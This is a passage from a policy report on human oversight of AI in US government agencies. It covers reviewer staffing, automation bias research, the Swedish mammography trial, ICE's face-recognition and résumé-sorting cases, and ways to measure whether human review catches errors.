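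In the United States, the nearest equivalent is the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. NIST advises organizations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight, to separate the roles of people and AI, and to make someone responsible for overriding or switching off a system that does not work as intended. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to revise the framework to remove its references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change, but not those to oversight.

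| Condition | M-25-21 | EU AI Act | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | "Intervention", without detail | Expressly required | Someone must be responsible for overriding the system |
| Time | Not mentioned | Only "necessary support" | No minimum |
| Source evidence | Not mentioned | Reviewers must be able to interpret the output | No express right to the file |
| Competence | Training and assessment | Competence, training, awareness of automation bias | Processes for operator proficiency |
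| Way to say no | Fail-safe, where practicable | Override, reversal and a stop control | A way to switch the system off |

An agency could therefore borrow most of a good standard from Article 14, but not a requirement for review time. None of the three texts sets a minimum number of minutes per decision or a ratio of reviewers to cases, so an agency could satisfy all of them on paper with too few staff to read the files.

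The EU Act is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometrics. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can lift that rule for police, migration and border work where they consider it disproportionate, so it may not apply in the areas where a mistake can lead to detention.

### REACH VET: a flag that prompts a call

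An agency can reduce how much depends on its software by attaching a mild consequence to the output, as VA does in its suicide-prevention program, REACH VET. The program's model, launched in April 2017, estimates suicide risk and identifies the veterans in the top 0.1%, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases*. Clinicians then contact those veterans. A second version, released in 2025, added risk factors such as military sexual trauma. VA officials told Nextgov/FCW that they designed such tools only to support clinicians' outreach and the training of crisis-line staff.

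The design fits the four considerations well. If the model is wrong about a veteran, the usual result is an unneeded conversation. The clinician can take hours or days to prepare, and learns things from the conversation that the model didn't have. The rank-based cutoff also limits the work, because a clinic with 20,000 patients would have about 20 in the top tier even if the scores drifted. If the cutoff were a fixed score, a change in the data could double the list overnight.

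Clinicians using REACH VET check the veterans the model flags, so their oversight does little for a high-risk veteran ranked just below the cutoff. OMB counts this as a risk in section 7 of M-25-21, where it includes cases in which an AI application "silently declines to take an action". To protect these veterans, VA would have to examine a sample of unflagged patients or make sure that clinicians do not take the absence of a flag as reassurance.

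The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, calls the program high-potential and high-risk. Veterans may lose trust if an algorithm seems to be driving their care, or if it misses people who need help. "Mild" here means mild compared with a hospital admission or a loss of benefits, since a call about suicide risk is not trivial for the person who gets it.

### Mobile Fortify: a match that may settle the matter

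Officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), both parts of DHS, use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people they stop. The officer photographs a person's face, and CBP's systems compare the photo with government records. If there is no match, the officer can scan the person's fingerprints with the phone's camera. People cannot refuse, and DHS keeps the images for 15 years, even if they match nothing. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* summarizes these details from a DHS privacy analysis.

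DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* classifies the app as high-impact and describes its output as "possible matches" with biographical information. On that description, the officer decides with AI advice. The officer is unusually well placed to do so because he or she can question the person, read a driver's license and compare the face with the photograph.

ICE officials appear to have told Congress something else. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said they had called an apparent match a "definitive" determination of a person's status. Thompson added that an officer may ignore a birth certificate if the app identifies the person as an alien, Common Dreams reports. This is a critic's account of what officials said, not the text of an instruction to officers. In October 2025, DHS declined to "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities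 or methods" when asked about the app.

If Thompson's account is right, ICE has kept the officer in the process but removed most of the reason for having one there. The birth certificate is the kind of evidence that the officer has and the system lacks, and it could expose either a false match or a correct match to an outdated record. Just Futures Law (2026), an immigrant rights group, warns that the app draws on databases that may be inaccurate. A face match can at best establish who someone is, so the app's information about citizenship depends on the records attached to the name.

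ICE is also poorly placed to call any match definitive because, by its own inventory entry, it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models, which CBP runs. In January 2026, eight months after officers began using the app, DHS still listed the app's testing, impact assessment, operator training and fail-safe as in progress. This did not yet break the rule, because OMB's deadline was three months away. DHS has since filled in most of the risk answers for its high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

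In at least one case, ICE's facial recognition app made an error that should have alerted anyone. When officers scanned a detained woman in Oregon in 2025, the app returned two different names, both incorrect. The second name alone proved that the app could be wrong, since the two names could not both be right. A CBP official described this in testimony that 404 Media obtained and published in *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*.

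One reported mistake does not give an error rate, and officers had used the app about 100,000 times by February 2026. But searching more images creates more chances for a false match. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the underlying databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images. If a matcher wrongly paired two strangers once in every billion comparisons, a search of all those images would still produce about one false candidate on average. A real search may cover fewer images and use a stricter cutoff, but the risk of a false match is why an officer needs a second source of evidence.

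Other parts of DHS do use one. According to a coalition letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2025), CBP, which developed the app, and the Transportation Security Administration both check federally issued identity documents when there is a problem with a match. DHS's central biometric office employs examiners to resolve matches that its software cannot, and in October 2026 it was planning a contract worth up to $100 million that includes this work, according to Biometric Update's *DHS plans $100M contract consolidating biometric identity decisions, accuracy oversight*.

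Officers outside DHS may get even less to work with. In November 2025, 404 Media reported that CBP had released a version for local police who help enforce immigration law. After a scan, that app shows an instruction either to contact ICE to detain the person or to let the person go. An officer who sees only that instruction has no evidence to weigh. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) describes an internal DHS document on a plan to offer a face-scanning app to potentially more than a thousand local agencies.

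The courts have not yet settled whether ICE may rely on a match in this way. Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in January 2026 over its Chicago-area enforcement campaign. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*, they argue, among other things, that DHS abandoned earlier limits on face recognition when it moved the technology from ports of entry to city streets. CBP used to let US citizens opt out and prove their identity with documents. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* shows that Judge Sara Ellis heard the case in September and set 17 November for a ruling on the government's motion to dismiss.

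On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on nothing more than "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He was refusing to dismiss a suit by a man whom detectives in Florence had jailed for check fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors had dropped the charges when the man showed that he had not been at the bank. The ruling came at an early stage, concerned a criminal arrest by local police and does not bind judges elsewhere. The complaint alleges that Florence's written policy already treated matches only as leads, so the policy alone did not prevent the arrest.

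### A benefits tool with 10,000 suspensions a month

Choosing a form of human oversight is easier than staffing it. Suppose a benefits agency's tool compares claims with wage and identity records and recommends 10,000 payment suspensions a month. Because a wrong suspension can leave a household without income, the agency requires a clerk to approve each one before payment stops.

The agency times its careful reviewers on real files and finds that a proper check takes 12 minutes: two to open the claim, three to read the wage record, four to go through the claimant's letters and earlier explanations, and three to write a reason. At 10,000 files a month, that comes to 2,000 hours. A full-time employee is paid for about 173 hours a month, but leave, training, meetings and other duties take up some of that time. If each reviewer has 120 hours a month for files, the agency needs 17 reviewers.

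| Reviewers | Hours a month | Minutes available per file | Files they can check at 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2,040 | 12.2 | 10,200 |
| 16 | 1,920 | 11.5 | 9,600 |
| 8 | 960 | 5.8 | 4,800 |

Seventeen clerks is the bare minimum, since a single vacancy pushes the average review time below 12 minutes per file. Files may also arrive unevenly. If a monthly data match delivers 5,000 files in one week, the team will have about 470 hours for 1,000 hours of work, and the last files will wait more than two weeks. The delay doesn't harm claimants, because payments continue until a clerk approves a suspension, but managers will feel pressure to hurry.

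Now suppose the agency has only eight reviewers, so a clerk has under six minutes for each claim. Opening the claim and reading the wage record would leave less than a minute for the letters and the written reason. The clerk would be tempted to skip the letters and copy the software's explanation, and the agency would still report that a person approved every suspension.

The agency has better options. Each month, the eight clerks could check 4,800 files properly and let the other payments continue, but the backlog would grow by 5,200 files. The agency could raise the tool's threshold so that it recommends fewer suspensions, which is part of designing the fail-safes. Hiring nine more reviewers would also solve the problem, if the agency can afford them.

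The agency could also copy REACH VET and change what a flag does. The tool could prompt a letter asking the claimant to explain the discrepancy, rather than recommend a suspension. If replies settled 4,000 of the cases in three minutes each, those would take 200 hours and the remaining 6,000 would take 1,200. The agency would then need 12 reviewers instead of 17 to cover the total of 1,400 hours. Some honest claimants will not answer because they have moved, cannot read the letter or are ill, so clerks would have to spend the full 12 minutes on each unanswered case and not treat silence as an admission.

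## Why reviewers miss AI errors and what helps them catch more

Even if the benefits agency hires all 17 reviewers and gives each the full 12 minutes per file, they will still approve some wrong suspensions. How many depends on how often the tool errs, when the reviewer sees its output and what the reviewer already believes about the claimant. Researchers have studied all three factors, though more often with doctors and paid volunteers than with government employees.

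### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead a clerk to make errors of commission, such as confirming a suspension that the wage records contradict, and errors of omission, such as paying an obviously suspicious claim because the tool did not flag it.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured errors of commission among 27 radiologists. Each radiologist rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had written the suggestions and made some of them wrong.

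| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but a wrong suggestion still misled the most experienced radiologists more often than not. A clerk who sees a fraud score and a short summary has less to go on than these radiologists, who had the full evidence and years of training in reading it.

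Chat tools can have a similar effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. Half of the physicians received advice with errors planted in three of the cases. They scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice. All 44 had completed 20 hours of AI training, which suggests that training alone may not be enough for agencies.

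Experiments on public-sector decisions are more reassuring. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three in the Netherlands, with 605 and 904 members of the public and then 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a decision about teachers, using a prediction of how well a teacher would perform and other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from human experts. People did not follow the algorithm significantly more than the experts in any of the three experiments.

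That finding is narrow. The researchers tested whether people defer to a machine more than to a human expert, but an agency mainly needs to know whether its clerks defer too much at all. The study also put the contradicting evidence on the page, whereas a clerk has to open the wage record and find it.

### Selective trust, rare errors and hurry

People also tend to accept advice that matches what they already believe, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. In their second experiment, 12.3% of participants followed a low prediction about a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, compared with 8.6% for other teachers. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or from experts made no significant difference.

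The pattern reversed among the civil servants, who took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and relied on a discriminatory risk algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal.

In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found the same selective trust among Dutch police officers using a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations had no effect on trust. The researchers see some benefit in this, since officers who do not trust blindly can correct a faulty system. But these officers will also reject sound recommendations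 that contradict their prejudices. In the benefits agency, a clerk who suspects that gig workers hide their income will probably check the flags on gig workers least carefully.

This happens outside experiments too. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* examines bail decisions in Kentucky, where the law set a lenient default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate risk.

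Rare errors are hard to catch, even for unbiased reviewers. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task much like screening baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

When an agency improves its tool, its reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. If those rates held for benefit files, a tool that is wrong in 10% of cases would leave 16 of its 100 errors uncaught in every 1,000 files, and a tool that is wrong in 1% of cases would leave three of its 10. The better tool would still do less harm because fewer errors would get through. At 12 minutes a file, a clerk reviews 30 files in six hours, so with a 1% error rate the clerk would see a wrong suspension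 about once every three working days and would be right to confirm the decision in every other file.

Time pressure makes all of this worse. A clerk with no time to open the wage record has only the tool's output to go on, and so can approve its mistakes without trusting it.

### Whether the reviewer improves the result

Reviewers will always miss some errors, so an agency also needs to know whether a person and an AI tool together do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

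People working with AI did much better than people working alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. The shortfall was 0.27 when participants chose between fixed options, as a clerk does when approving or rejecting a flag.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better at the task alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 below the AI's alone. One research team ran several tasks with the same screens, the same pool of participants and equally accurate software. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, and together they reached 69%. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people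 who are good at a task also know when to overrule the software, but they did not test this directly.

The experiments behind these averages varied widely in their results, and most took place on platforms that the researchers built for the purpose. AI systems have also improved a lot since mid-2023, so there are probably now more tasks where adding a person makes the result worse.

A federal agency cannot drop the reviewer, because M-25-21 requires human oversight for every high-impact use. This evidence alone would not justify doing so either, since accuracy scores usually count every mistake equally, even though a wrongful suspension does more harm than a missed fraud. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy but stops the worst mistakes could still be worth having.

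The evidence does count against having the clerk repeat the tool's work. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in most of the experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. Those averaged a gain of 0.22 over the better of the two alone, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the benefits agency, dividing the work would mean that the software matches wage records while the clerks call employers and claimants, who know things that are not in the file.

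### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at Lund University randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that procedure or to one in which AI software analyzed the images first. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson et al., 2025) reported the cancers that the radiologists found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) counted the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screenings or within two years after a woman's last one.

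| Outcome | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, though the trial showed that AI-supported screening was no worse on that measure. The other results are clearer. Radiologists with AI caught a larger share of cancers, raised no more false alarms and did 44% fewer readings.

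The procedure worked as follows.

1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologist first read the images without the software's marks, and only then switched on the marks that highlighted suspicious spots. The software offered marks only for scores of 8 and above.
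4. A radiologist decided whether to call the woman back. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, the instruction was to call her back unless the alarm was obviously false.

The software probably helped mainly by directing the radiologists' attention. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) covers the first 80,000 women. Only 7% of the women in the AI group got a score of 10, but they had 208 of the 244 cancers detected in that group. The software sent their examinations to a second reader. Screening found cancer in about one in 14 of those examinations, compared with about one in 1,000 of the others.

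The radiologists were also free to disagree with the software, and often did. Despite the instruction, they called back only 189 women from the 490 examinations that the software placed in the highest-risk group, and 136 of those women had cancer. Reviewers who simply approved the software's ratings would have called back nearly all 490.

Skill also mattered. Most of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year, and the hospital let only those with more than two years' experience read alone.

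The researchers did not test these features separately, so the trial cannot show which one mattered most. Radiologists saw the AI's marks late, but its risk score was on the screen from the start, so their first judgments were not fully independent of the AI. Lång and colleagues did this deliberately, to make use of the bias that the AI introduced. They expected a low score to make radiologists less inclined to raise a false alarm and a high score to make them less inclined to dismiss a real cancer. They also warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on the software over time.

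The trial does not contradict Vaccaro and colleagues either. Radiologists with AI did better than radiologists without it, just as people with AI outperformed people without it on average in the 106 experiments. The trial had no group in which the software decided alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the software.

Agencies should be careful about assuming they would get the same result. A radiologist who calls a woman back learns from a biopsy who was right, while a benefits clerk who confirms a wrong suspension may never hear about it, particularly if the claimant does not appeal. The procedure is easier to copy. An agency could have two clerks review the suspensions with the most serious consequences and one clerk review the rest, and could show the software's detailed findings only after the clerk has read the file.

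### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, argues that governments expect far more of human overseers than people can do. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that call for such oversight. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some stress that staff may depart from its advice, and some demand that human input be "meaningful". Nearly all depend on a person noticing when the algorithm is wrong and correcting it.

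Green claims that people cannot reliably oversee software. They follow wrong outputs, and when they do override the software, they often make the decision worse or less fair. Green therefore argues that policies requiring human oversight do harm, because they make faulty tools look safe enough to adopt and let vendors and agency leaders blame the employee using the tool when something goes wrong.

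Live face recognition in London fits the first claim. University of Essex researchers Fussey and Murray (2019) observed police trials in which the software produced 42 matches. The officers' review had some value, since they rejected 16 matches and judged 26 credible, but 14 of the 22 people they stopped were the wrong person. Officers using Mobile Fortify, the face-scanning app, have to make much the same judgment.

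Green wants to replace human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only after democratic approval.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told them about the fault, but they had spoken to the caller and could read the case records, so they had other information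 to check the score against. Green acknowledges this case. Together with the mammography trial, it is strong evidence against any claim that people in general cannot oversee an algorithm.

Another reply is that overseers do more than catch errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists other reasons to put a person in the process, such as giving the affected person a human to deal with, having someone who can justify the decision, and slowing things down. A clerk who explains a suspension over the phone is useful even if the clerk never finds a mistake. But M-25-21 presents oversight as a way to manage risk, and an agency that defends its reviewers on grounds of dignity should stop counting them as an error check.

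Green's remedy would be slow and expensive to apply to all of the government's roughly 3,600 disclosed uses of AI, but much less so if limited to high-impact uses. M-25-21 already covers part of the remedy's first stage through its testing and impact assessment practices, but it does not call for evidence that human reviewers catch errors and has no equivalent of public approval.

On balance, Green's first claim is too sweeping as a description of people but about right as a default assumption. Reviewers did well when they were skilled, had their own information and could disagree freely, and badly when they had little beyond the suggestion on the screen. An agency that does not know which conditions its clerks work under should not assume the better ones.

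Experiments cannot settle the second claim, about legitimizing bad tools, but federal practice gives it considerable support. DHS and OPM have both accepted human review as a reason to exempt some tools from safeguards. A FedScoop commentary warns that a reviewer may satisfy the requirement on paper without being able to challenge the system. Green has not changed position since. In February 2025, Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, *In the Media*, 2025).

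### Redesigning the review task

Changing what reviewers see, and in what order, costs an agency less than hiring experts. Researchers have tested several such changes, with mixed results.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of making people think before relying on AI advice, such as having them decide before the advice appeared or making them wait for it. Across 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing an explanation with the advice did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

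Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice can also lead reviewers to reject correct advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional finding first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. The extra step did not lengthen the task. Judging first therefore makes reviewers more independent, but whether it makes them more accurate depends on how good they are without help. It suits decisions about suspensions, where wrongly approving one does more harm than wrongly rejecting one.

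The benefits agency cannot hide the flag from its clerks, because they see only flagged claims, but it can hide the reason for the flag at first. The clerk would read the claim, the wage record and the letters, record whether the payment should stop, and only then see that the software had found two jobs under one Social Security number. A clerk who had found nothing wrong would then know what to check.

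**Showing source evidence.** Explanations alone have a weak record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that they made no significant difference to how well people performed with AI, and they did not affect the Dutch police officers' trust. An explanation helps when it makes checking easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 participants who solved mazes with AI help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much quicker to verify. For a fraud flag, a link to the disputed line of the wage record is likely to help the reviewer more than a paragraph on why the score is high.

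**Flagging uncertainty.** Displaying the AI's confidence also made no significant difference in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. Expressing doubt in plain words may work better. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with the help of a language model. When the model's answers included a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with them less and answered more accurately. The mammography trial suggests that scores are better used to decide who looks at a case. For example, a rule could send claims that score 9 to a second clerk, rather than relying on the first clerk to see the score and slow down.

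**Rotating the work.** Concentration lapses during long, repetitive checking. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) tested whether changing the order of cases helps, using England's breast screening program and about 1.2 million women. In half of the batches, the second radiologist read the images in the opposite order from the first, so that they would not both be tired for the same cases. Cancer detection rates were nearly identical, at 0.88% and 0.87%. This counts against changing the order as a remedy for fatigue, though not against breaks or changes of task. The benefits agency has a different reason to rotate clerks. If each clerk always handles the same kind of claimant, one clerk's prejudice affects every case of that kind.

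**Requiring written reasons.** The evidence here is more about accountability than writing. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated cockpit with an automated aid. Students who were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer automation errors. A written reason should have a similar effect if someone reads it and the clerk expects to have to defend it. A box where the clerk can paste the software's explanation probably has no such effect.

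Writing reasons also takes time. In the benefits example, it takes three of the 12 minutes spent on each file, or 500 hours a month for 10,000 files, which is the work of about four reviewers. Requiring a short reason for every decision, naming the document that settled it, adds the same step whether a clerk confirms or rejects a flag. Managers will be tempted to ask for reasons only when a clerk disagrees with the tool, but rejecting a flag would then take longer than confirming it, and clerks in a hurry would confirm.

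Most of these effects were measured in short experiments with people who had no caseload or supervisor. An agency should check how well any of these methods works with its own reviewers before relying on it.

### ICE's résumé-sorting error

In January 2026, NBC News reported that software at ICE had sent recruits with no police background into a course meant for experienced officers. The report relied on two unnamed law enforcement officials. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* (2026) and Gizmodo's *AI Tool Reportedly Sent ICE Recruits Into the Field Without Proper Training* give detailed accounts.

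ICE was trying to hire 10,000 people by the end of 2025 and used what officials described as an AI tool to sort résumés. Recruits with law enforcement experience took four weeks of training online. The others had to attend an eight-week course in Georgia that covered immigration law and gun handling. The tool put anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer" into the online group, including compliance officers and applicants who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers.

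ICE noticed in mid-fall that most of the new applicants had ended up in the group for experienced officers. It then began reviewing résumés by hand and bringing recruits back for the full course. The officials did not know how many recruits had gone to field offices without proper training, or how many of those had begun making arrests. They said that field offices train recruits further before sending them out, and that those affected had probably received this training.

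Neither outlet describes anyone checking the sorting before ICE assigned people to courses. If nobody did, the failure was a missing check rather than automation bias. There were also at least three easy ways to catch the error.

- **Counting.** A recruiter who knew roughly what share of past applicants had police experience would have found it odd that most of this group did.
- **Sampling.** Suppose that 30% of the people in the short course had no police background. A random sample of 20 résumés would then have included at least one of them 99.9% of the time. Even if only 10% were wrongly placed, the chance would have been 88%. At three minutes a résumé, the sample takes an hour.
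- **Asking for a reason.** ICE could have required staff to enter the name of the police agency and the dates of service before assigning anyone to the online course. For a compliance officer, the field would have stayed empty.

The first two checks would have exposed the fault in the tool, and the third would have stopped individual mistakes. ICE needed to apply the third only to recruits assigned to the short course, because sending a former police officer to Georgia by mistake wastes a few weeks, while the opposite mistake can put an untrained, armed officer on the street.

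A later check might also have caught the error, but ICE had weakened it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in September that recruits with police experience faced even less scrutiny in their background checks than other recruits, and that agents started work before their full checks were complete. Recruits whom the tool wrongly labeled as experienced may therefore have had lighter checks of the same history that it had misclassified. ICE told the newspaper that in July it had lengthened its academy training and instructed past graduates to attend more.

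The minimum practices may not have covered this tool. OMB presumes that software for screening federal applicants is high-impact, but its deadline for the practices was still months away when ICE made the error. If the software only looked for a word, it followed a rule that a person wrote, which puts it outside OMB's definition of AI. ICE would then have had no duty under M-25-21 to test it or have anyone review its output, although the recruits and the people they arrested would have faced the same risk.

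## Measuring whether human review works

The benefits agency's records show how many suspensions its clerks approved and how many they reversed, but not which of those decisions were right. To find out, the agency has to determine the correct answer for at least some files without relying on the tool or the clerk. An agency that skips this step may not know how many errors its clerks catch.

### Five measures

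| Measure | Definition | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Reversals as a share of all AI outputs reviewed | Case records |
| Catch rate | Share of the wrong outputs that reviewers reverse | Planted errors or a second review |
| False reversal rate | Share of the correct outputs that reviewers reverse | A second look at the reversals |
| Time per file | Minutes from opening a file to deciding it | System log |
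| Agreement | How often two people who judge a file separately reach the same answer, corrected for chance | Blind second review |

Agencies are most likely to report the override rate and the time per file because both are easy to collect, but neither measures whether a decision was right.

Very short review times are still informative. In the staffing example, opening the claim and reading the wage record took five minutes, so a clerk who approves a file in two has not checked it properly. Long times are weak evidence of a proper check, because a clerk can leave a file open over lunch. A log of the documents each clerk opened is better evidence. In *Counting the Bandages*, a 2026 experiment, an AI model reviewed short documents with planted mistakes. All 16 mistakes that got through came from reviews that never looked up a line exposing them, while all 20 reviews that did look one up corrected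 the mistake. Clerks can read a document and still miss the problem, so the pattern will be less consistent with people.

Raw agreement is misleading when nearly every answer is the same. Two clerks who each approve 97% of suspensions without reading them would agree on about 94% of files by chance. Statisticians therefore use kappa, which is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. Kappa is zero when agreement is no better than chance and one when it is perfect. If the two clerks agreed on 95% of files, their kappa would be only 0.14.

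### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose the tool recommends 10,000 suspensions, of which 400 are wrong, and the clerks reverse 300. The result depends on which 300.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suspensions reversed | 240 | 60 |
| Correct suspensions reversed | 60 | 240 |
| Wrong suspensions left standing | 160 | 340 |
| **Wrong decisions after review** | **220 (2.2%)** | **580 (5.8%)** |
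| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 15% |
| False reversal rate | 0.6% | 2.5% |

Without review, 400 decisions would be wrong. Team A's review removes almost half of these errors, while Team B's adds 180. Review lowers the number of errors only if more than half of the reversals are right.

The total counts all mistakes equally. Team B still spared 60 households a wrongful suspension, but it also let through 240 payments that should have stopped. An agency that considers a wrongful suspension more than four times as bad as an improper payment would conclude that even Team B did more good than harm. The agency should decide how to weigh the two mistakes before it sees the results.

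Team B isn't guessing either, since 300 random reversals would have included only about 12 of the wrong suspensions. Signal detection theory, a statistical method from psychology, separates reviewers' ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones from their readiness to reverse. The ability measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is z(catch rate) − z(false reversal rate), where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on the bell curve. Team A scores about 2.8, Team B 0.9, and a clerk who reverses files at random scores zero. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that studies measuring only accuracy and agreement with the AI cannot show whether a screen design has changed how much evidence people demand before deciding. A manager who tells Team B to override more would also change its readiness to reverse, but not its ability.

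No single override rate is right for every agency. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds in a model that readiness to accept AI advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. The right rate also changes as the tool improves. If the tool's errors fell from 400 to 100 and Team A kept the same catch and false reversal rates, the team would correct 60 errors and introduce about 62.

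An override rate of zero deserves more suspicion, but only over a long enough period. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. A clerk who spends 120 hours a month deciding files at 12 minutes each gets through 600. If 4% of the tool's outputs are wrong and the clerk catches 60% of the errors, the chance of a month without an override is less than one in a million. If 1% are wrong, that chance is about 3%, and the chance of a week without an override is about 40%.

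### Override rates that agencies have published

Unusually detailed figures are public for ICE's Risk Classification Assessment, which scores people whom officers have arrested and recommends detention or release. The tool appears to follow rules that ICE wrote, so it may not count as AI under OMB's definition, but officers review its output as they would an AI system's.

The DHS inspector general's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015) reports that officers overrode the tool in 49,861 of 228,095 cases, or 21.9%, between July 2012 and December 2013. The tool made no recommendation in 41,971 of the 228,095 cases. If officers could override it only when it made a recommendation, the rate was 26.8%.

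ICE then changed the scoring, and the override rate fell to 7.6% for January to August 2014. ICE cited the drop as progress but said some overrides were desirable. DHS OIG replied that ICE's metrics measured whether the tool matched "the decisions officers would already make". ICE did not track how many people absconded after the tool recommended their release, or how often immigration judges offered bond to people ICE had decided to hold. These outcomes would have given some evidence of which overrides were right. ICE rejected these measures, saying it had not built the tool to predict judges' rulings.

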